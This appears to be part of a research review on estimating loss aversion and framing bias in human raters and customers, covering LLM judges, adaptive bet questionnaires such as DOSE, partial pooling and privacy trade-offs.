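The gains depended on whether the judge could recognise the bias. For the 21 types it identified with more than 85% accuracy, the method beat a fixed β by more than 80 points. For the four types where its accuracy was below 55%, the improvement was at most one point. For CogBias, even these results required 20 labelled examples of each bias, which Horter and colleagues used to find the types where the judge tended to pick the wrong answer as biased. They then reversed its verdicts for those types.

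They also chose k and θ using questions with known answers, and they say both may vary with the rater population. The effect could be large. If D is 0.6 and k is 10, β is 0.27 when θ is 0.5 and 0.73 when θ is 0.7. Suppose a company tunes θ on raters who often fall for a bias, then hires raters who seldom do. More of the new raters' suspicious-looking choices will be sincere, but the system will discount them as heavily as before.

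Loss aversion poses another problem because CogBias uses a fixed measure of bias to decide which answer is correct. A judge that applied this measure to a poor household's refusal to risk its food money would treat a sensible choice as an error. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the danger of paternalism, but say they reinterpret choices only where long-running experiments have shown people to be less rational. For loss aversion, those experiments have given conflicting results about how common the bias is.

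### Language models as judges and simulated people

A judge also needs to recognise human biases without copying them. *Mimicry without understanding* tested this with two older models, ChatGPT-4o and Qwen 2.5. In one experiment, the researchers described an invented study in which people had accepted or refused various coin tosses, then offered the models the same tosses. ChatGPT's average loss-aversion coefficient (λ) was 1.26 after it read about 10,583 loss-averse people, 1.22 after it read about only 43 such people, and 1.07 after it read about people who favoured gains. Qwen's λ moved further, from about 0.94 to 1.74.

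Abstracts of real research had a similar effect. ChatGPT's λ was 1.09 with no abstract, 1.79 after the abstract of Brown and colleagues' meta-analysis, which reports strong loss aversion, and 1.04 after an abstract that reports very little. The models copied loss aversion even though the research describes it as a bias. The prompt told them to answer using only the text provided, which may explain some of the effect. The experiment with the invented study included no such instruction, so it is better evidence of copying. A developer who adds research on loss aversion to a judge's prompt to help it detect the bias could make the judge more loss averse.

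Other models lean the opposite way from people on some biases. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave seven models 30 decision scenarios, five for each of six biases, from the collection that also supplied CogBias. Scores run from −1 to 1, and positive scores mean a shift in the human direction. Anchoring scored 0.16, but framing scored −0.34, a reliable reversal. Loss aversion averaged −0.59 and was negative in all seven models. However, results varied so much across its five scenarios that the uncertainty range runs from −0.91 to 0.03, so the reversal may not hold for other scenarios.

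A correction designed for people would increase the error if a model's bias ran in the opposite direction. Suppose a model would choose a risky option 50% of the time if wording had no influence, but loss wording lowers this to 40%. A correction that assumes the human pattern, in which loss wording increases risky choices, might subtract 15 points. The corrected figure would be 25%, and the error would grow from 10 points to 25.

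Whether a model has a framing bias depends on the task. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* compared 20 language models with 360 American participants in choices between simple bets. The models trained for mathematical reasoning were almost unaffected by gain and loss wording, although Kraishan found reversed framing effects in reasoning models too. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, these models' choices correlated at 0.86 to 1.00 with those of an agent that always takes the higher average payoff, compared with 0.14 for the human participants. The study used only three pairs of bets, similar to classic problems that lead people to depart from this rule, so people's choices may be closer to the agent's in other cases.

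The most human-like of the leading models had a correlation of only 0.42 with the participants. Even a perfect match would reveal little about individuals or other countries, because the researchers treated all 360 Americans as a single population. If half of them always chose the safe bet and half always chose the risky one, a model that chose at random would match the population's 50% rate without resembling any of the participants.

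Developers might try to solve this by telling a model whom to imitate. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, gave two small models 400 invented personas of different ages and both sexes. When asked directly about each persona's attitude to risk, one model, Llama, called 94.5% of the women risk averse but only 24.5% of the men. When the models had to choose between bets as those personas, neither showed significant differences in λ by age or sex. Llama's fitted λ was 0.49 for women and 0.52 for men.

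Liu, Yang and Tam trained the models on the labels from the direct question to make the models' choices fit the personas better. This risks teaching a model to act out a stereotype. In Chapman and colleagues' survey of the American public, the difference in loss aversion between women and men was too small to be clear.

*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compared simulated choices with real ones from four places, including Hong Kong and Dhaka. ChatGPT-4o overstated people's risk aversion in all four and seemed to simulate much the same attitude to risk everywhere. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) found that GPT-4o was risk-neutral by default, but that instructions to be more or less open to experience changed this. Such instructions make simulated people differ, but a company would still need data from real people to know whether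 those differences are realistic.

### The missing test on real populations

None of the studies reviewed here measured harm to a real population from a bias correction estimated on a different one. The evaluations in Humanline and by Ethayarajh and colleagues relied mainly on benchmarks and on language models as judges, while Horter and colleagues simulated their biased raters. The argument that a transferred correction does harm therefore rests on calculations about wrong bias models and on measured differences between groups, such as American students and the American public. There is also no direct evidence that a transferred correction helps people.

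A shopping app could run such a test by randomly assigning customers to recommendations that don't correct for loss aversion, that correct for it using a λ estimated from students, or that correct for it using a λ estimated from the customers themselves. It could then compare how many purchases each group returned, and how many customers said a month later that they would buy the same thing again.

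## Estimating bias and preference together for each population

A learner can estimate the loss-aversion coefficient (λ) together with what the person values, instead of taking λ from an experiment on other people. In the example of the customer who refused a coin toss that would win her a $150 rail pass or cost her $100, the learner might start with equal odds that λ is 1 or 2.25, and that the pass is worth $150 or $50 to her. With the same α and β as before, her refusal raises the probability that the pass is worth only $50 to 61%, compared with 78% when λ was fixed at 1 and 52% when it was fixed at 2.25.

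A second bet with a cash prize helps, because the learner already knows what $150 in cash is worth. If she accepts the cash version of the toss, λ is probably 1 (83%), and the probability that she cares little for the pass rises to 73%. If she refuses the cash version too, λ is probably 2.25 (88%), and that probability of her caring little for the pass falls to 55%.

### Inferring values, beliefs and biases jointly

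Evans and colleagues applied this idea to false beliefs and temptation. Their model describes a person by five unknowns: what she values, what she believes, how steeply she discounts the future (k), how random her choices are, and whether she foresees her own temptations. A reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. Someone who discounts this way may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, yet take the $100 when day 30 arrives. The learner gives every combination of the unknowns the same starting probability, within set limits, and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule as it observes her actions.

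In the test, a character crosses a small map to get lunch. Over three episodes he eats at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once, after a detour that keeps him away from the donuts. A model that leaves out temptation infers that he prefers donuts. The full model gives a 59% probability that he prefers the café, since someone who knows he would give in to temptation has a reason to take the detour. Evans and colleagues showed the episodes to 50 people, and 54% of them also inferred that he prefers the café.

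That result has a margin of error of 7 points, so it doesn't rule out an even split. The test also compares the model with onlookers' guesses about an invented character, who has no true preference to recover. Evans and colleagues themselves called for a better standard. Onlookers in different countries may explain the same behaviour differently, so a model that matches one group's guesses might not match another's.

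The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of biases, because the program checks every combination of values. Five unknowns with ten possible values each give 100,000 combinations, and a sixth raises the total to a million.

### Learning the bias from data

Joint inference still needs a list of possible biases. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to do without one in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They trained a neural network to predict a person's actions from a map and its rewards, so that the network would learn whatever bias the person had.

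Since any values can fit any behaviour under some bias model, they still needed assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, and added one of two further assumptions. In one version, the learner is given the person's rewards for 7,000 tasks. It trains the network on these, then holds the network fixed and searches for the rewards that best explain the behaviour in another 1,000. In the other version, they assumed that the person is close to optimal. The learner first trains the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together on 8,000 tasks. Without that initial training, this version earned only about 3% of the available reward.

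The six people were simulated. One was unbiased, two were prone to temptation, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident and one was underconfident. Each also had a version that acted with random noise. The table averages the results for the six without noise and the six with it. Each percentage is the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner earned when it used the inferred rewards.

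| Method | People without noise | People with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner, assumes no bias | 96% | 48% |
| Network, assumes no bias | 87% | 47% |
| Network, assumes noise only | 75% | 85% |
| Network, learns the bias, some rewards known | 87% | 92% |
| Network, learns the bias, no rewards known | 87% | 86% |

Learning the bias was the safest choice for someone who didn't know whether the person was noisy. But it beat the better of the two fixed assumptions by less than 8 points among noisy people, and by almost nothing among the others. Replacing the exact planner with a network lowered performance by about 9 points when there was no noise. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit, and recommended a middle ground between learning from data and using known biases.

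For loss aversion, bets with cash prizes could serve as the tasks with known rewards. The assumption that people behave the same way across tasks is harder to defend, because measured λ changes with the range of gains and losses offered. A network trained on one country's users would also be just another fixed correction if a company used it in a different country.

### Models fitted to longer behaviour

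Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a sequence of actions, and usually assumes that people plan far ahead. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which planning depth varies with the situation. The researchers fitted it to 52 people who crossed a simulated road and 47 who overtook cars in a driving game. On new episodes, it predicted 65% of actions in the road-crossing task, compared with 55% for a standard method, and 72% in the driving game, compared with 63%. Training it took about four times as much computing as training the standard method.

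These gains don't show that the inferred rewards were better. The rewards from the two methods agreed almost as closely as those from repeated runs of a single method, so the more realistic model changed the predictions more than it changed the rewards. A network that imitated people without inferring any rewards predicted even better, at 69% and 79%.

Imitation also has a weakness, which *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) illustrates with Danish car taxes. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, so past data contain little evidence of how buyers would respond to a large cut. Economists instead estimated what buyers wanted and simulated the cut. A company planning an unfamiliar kind of fee in its shopping app has a similar reason to estimate preferences and biases separately.

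The opposite problem, inferring a bias when the goals are known, is easier but not always solvable. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, inferred what simulated drivers tended to overlook. They point out that someone who drives mostly in southern California may pay less attention to ice than someone from North Dakota, a bias that comes from local experience. In a realistic simulator, 12 minutes of driving was enough to recover the drivers' biases. In a simpler one, a tendency to overlook traffic cones was easy to recover, but a tendency to overlook parked cars was not, because hitting a parked car was penalized so heavily that drivers mostly paid attention to parked cars whatever their bias. Similarly, a customer who can't afford a loss will refuse a bet whether her λ is 1 or 3, so her refusal reveals little about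 λ.

Biases may also change while the learner is estimating them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for learning how people fall short of optimal choice, including Evans and colleagues' method, assume that a person's way of acting stays fixed. A person may become less loss averse about a product as she gets to know it, and an estimate from her first month would then be out of date.

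### Choosing the most informative bet

All these methods work better with informative choices, and a company can get those by asking. Chapman and colleagues' surveys of Americans used a procedure called Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE), which picks each bet in the light of the person's earlier answers. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Attitudes in the U.S. Population*, describe how it works:

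1. List many combinations of λ, risk aversion and consistency of choice, and give each a starting probability.
2. For every available bet, calculate how likely a person with each combination would be to accept.
3. Offer the bet whose answer is expected to provide the most information.
4. Update the probabilities with Bayes' rule and return to step 2, until the estimate is precise enough or the questions run out.

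The expected information from a question is

Σₖ Σₐ pₖ · lₖ(a) · log[ lₖ(a) / Σⱼ pⱼ lⱼ(a) ]

where pₖ is the current probability of combination k, and lₖ(a) is the probability that someone with that combination gives answer a. The ratio is far from 1 when different kinds of people would answer differently.

Suppose λ is either 0.8 or 2 with equal probability, β is 1, and every dollar counts the same. Each bet offers an even chance of winning $10 or losing some amount.

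| Possible loss | Accepts if λ = 0.8 | Accepts if λ = 2 | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 99% | 95% | 0.01 bits |
| $8 | 86% | 5% | 0.56 bits |
| $20 | 5% | Almost 0% | 0.02 bits |

DOSE would offer the $8 bet, since nearly everybody accepts the first bet and refuses the last. If a person with a λ of 0.8 refuses it by mistake, the probability that DOSE assigns to that value falls to 13%. If she then accepts a similar bet, that probability rises back to 73%. A method that discards half of the range after each answer could never recover from the mistake.

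Chapman and colleagues tested DOSE on 10,000 simulated people. The average error in λ was 21% after ten questions and 15% after twenty, compared with 36% for the usual price lists, in which people choose between a bet and a series of sure amounts. The simulated people chose according to the same kind of formula that DOSE assumes, which real people may not do. But the researchers also used real answers from 120 students, who each answered 140 questions. The estimate of λ after 20 questions picked by DOSE was as close to the final estimate as the one after 45 questions in random order.

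Price lists can also miss many loss-tolerant people, as the method in the two Dutch surveys may have. In one survey, 37% of participants answered too inconsistently to produce any λ. The lists produced an estimate for only 50% of those in the lowest quarter of cognitive ability, compared with 70% in the highest.

The later paper *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) reports that the method was also faster in a survey of 2,000 Americans and gave more stable estimates of attitudes to risk and delay.

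DOSE has practical drawbacks. The survey company's website could not choose questions in real time, so Chapman and colleagues had to work out every possible path in advance. With a fine grid of parameters, twenty questions would have given more than 500,000 paths, so they used a coarser grid to select the questions. Participants might also refuse good bets, hoping for better ones later. To make the pattern harder to spot, the researchers limited the top prize in every second round of the ten-question series.

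### Combining a person's answers with the population average

Few users will answer twenty questions about bets. Partial pooling makes better use of a few answers by combining each person's own data with the average of the population:

estimate = m + w(x − m), where w = s² / (s² + e²/n)

Here m is the population average, x is the average of the person's n measurements, s is the spread between people, and e is the error of one measurement. The weight w on the person's own data grows with n.

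Suppose a person's measured λ is 0.8, the measurement error is 0.6 and the spread between people is 0.5. Then w is 0.41 after one measurement and 0.87 after ten measurements that also average 0.8.

| Assumed population average | Estimate after one measurement | Estimate after ten measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.51 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

If this person is indifferent between accepting and refusing a coin toss that would either win her an item or cost her $100, the item's estimated value to her after one measurement is $151 or $92, depending on the assumed population average. After ten measurements, the estimates are $95 and $83. A wrong average therefore harms new users most, and a loss-tolerant user can look clearly loss averse if the company took its average from a more loss-averse country.

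Ten measurements help this much only if their errors are independent. An error caused by the questionnaire, for example by a lopsided range of bets, is the same every time and doesn't average out. If all ten measurements share an error of 0.4, the estimates are 1.30 and 0.88, so they still depend a good deal on the assumed average.

A company can estimate the population average to within about 0.15 by measuring 100 randomly chosen customers once each. Chapman and colleagues paid participants about $9 each in their 2015 survey, so at that rate the data would cost $900 per country. This is a small price for avoiding an error as large as the gap between 1.51 and 0.92. The average would be biased, though, if mainly students or keen gamblers agreed to take part.

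The formula also assumes that people cluster around the average. In a population split evenly between a λ of 1 and a λ of 3.5, it would pull everyone's estimate towards 2.25. With enough data, a company could check for separate clusters and pool data within each one.

### Group labels and privacy

A company could also replace the overall average with one for the user's country, age or income group. *Learning to Represent Individual Differences for Choice Decision Making* (Chen, Weng and colleagues, 2022) allows a rough comparison between such labels and people's own choices. In the study, 1,205 participants each made 64 choices between bets.

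| Information used to predict choices | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| The bets alone | 70.1% |
| The bets and 11 demographic details, including age, race, income and religion | 73.5% |
| The bets and the person's other choices, with partial pooling | 74.9% |
| The bets and short answers about topics of interest | 75.7% |

The differences are small, and the models vary in more than the information they used. Still, a partially pooled model that used no information about the participants except their choices did slightly better than a neural network with all 11 demographic details. Each bet offered only gains or only losses, so the study provides no evidence about λ.

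In the 30-country experiment, country explained about 30% of the variance in students' λ. The next table shows how much knowing a person's country would help a learner estimate that person's λ. It gives the typical error in the estimate when the learner knows the relevant averages exactly. It assumes a measurement error of 0.6 and a standard deviation in λ of 0.6 among people from all countries combined, which leaves about 0.5 within each country.

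| Measurements of the person's λ | Country unknown | Country known |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Two measurements of a person without knowing their country give a more accurate estimate than one measurement with it, and after ten measurements, knowing the country makes almost no difference. A company that can ask a few more questions about bets therefore has little reason to ask about nationality. It has even less reason to ask about age or income, because studies disagree on whether their effects are positive or negative.

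Relying on group averages can also amount to stereotyping. With little data on a person, the learner treats her almost entirely as a typical member of her group. This most affects new customers and people who share little about themselves. If the company wrongly believes that older people are more loss averse, its assistant may withhold good but risky offers from a 70-year-old who would have wanted them.

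Chen and colleagues suggest that open questions, such as which topics interest a person, may feel less intrusive than questions about demographics. But they cite research in which people's writing revealed their age, gender and political views. Users might then disclose the same facts without realising it, which is arguably worse for privacy than being asked directly and being able to decline.

### Acting cautiously across several bias models

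When an assistant has to act before it can estimate λ well, it can check what each plausible value would imply. Suppose λ could be 0.8, 1 or 2.25 for the person who is indifferent to a gamble between winning the item and losing $100. The item is then worth $80, $100 or $225 to her. If it costs $90, buying it would leave her $10 worse off if λ is 0.8, $10 better off if it is 1, and $135 better off if it is 2.25.

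If the assistant follows a rule that avoids the worst possible outcome, it would not buy, because buying could lose her $10. If it follows a rule that minimises her largest possible regret, it would buy, because her regret could reach $135 if it doesn't buy but only $10 if it does. At a price of $200, it would not buy under either rule. The learner could also weight each case by its probability, as the joint inference of Evans and colleagues allows, but the choice would again depend on the starting probabilities.

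A cautious assistant that buys only when the purchase is worthwhile under every λ on its list would never pay more than $80, so a person with a λ of 2.25 would miss many purchases she wanted. Adding more bias models to the list makes this worse. For any values she might have, some bias model would explain her choices, so an assistant that excluded no bias model could not rule out that she hates the item. The designer must still decide which models are plausible.

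Better estimates reduce the need for caution. In the pooling example with a population average of 1, the 95% range for the item's value is about $17 to $167 after one measurement and $48 to $117 after ten. The assistant could buy when the price is below the range, decline when it is above, and ask the user when it is inside. After ten measurements, the range of prices that require asking would be less than half as wide as after one.

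### Showing both wordings

Framing effects have a simpler remedy that needs no model of the bias and no personal data. A company can describe the same options to some raters as gains and to others as losses. With 200 randomly assigned raters per wording, it could measure the framing effect among its own raters to within about 10 percentage points. An estimate from another country could be wrong by more than that without the company knowing.

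Suppose 30% choose the risky option under the gain wording and 65% under the loss wording. The midpoint, 47.5%, is the true preference only if the two wordings distort choices equally in opposite directions. It is safer for the company to treat the result as a range from 30% to 65% and look for further evidence before acting on it.

Showing both wordings to the same person reveals whether she is consistent, which matters more for a personal assistant. But it doubles the number of questions, and she may notice the repetition and repeat her first answer. Spacing out the questions or changing the topic reduces this risk, though a new topic can alter her answer for other reasons.

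Rewording helps less with loss aversion. The rail-pass customer may refuse the coin toss however the app describes it, because she could lose $100. To find out whether she dislikes losses or doesn't want the pass, the app would still have to offer her the toss with a cash prize.
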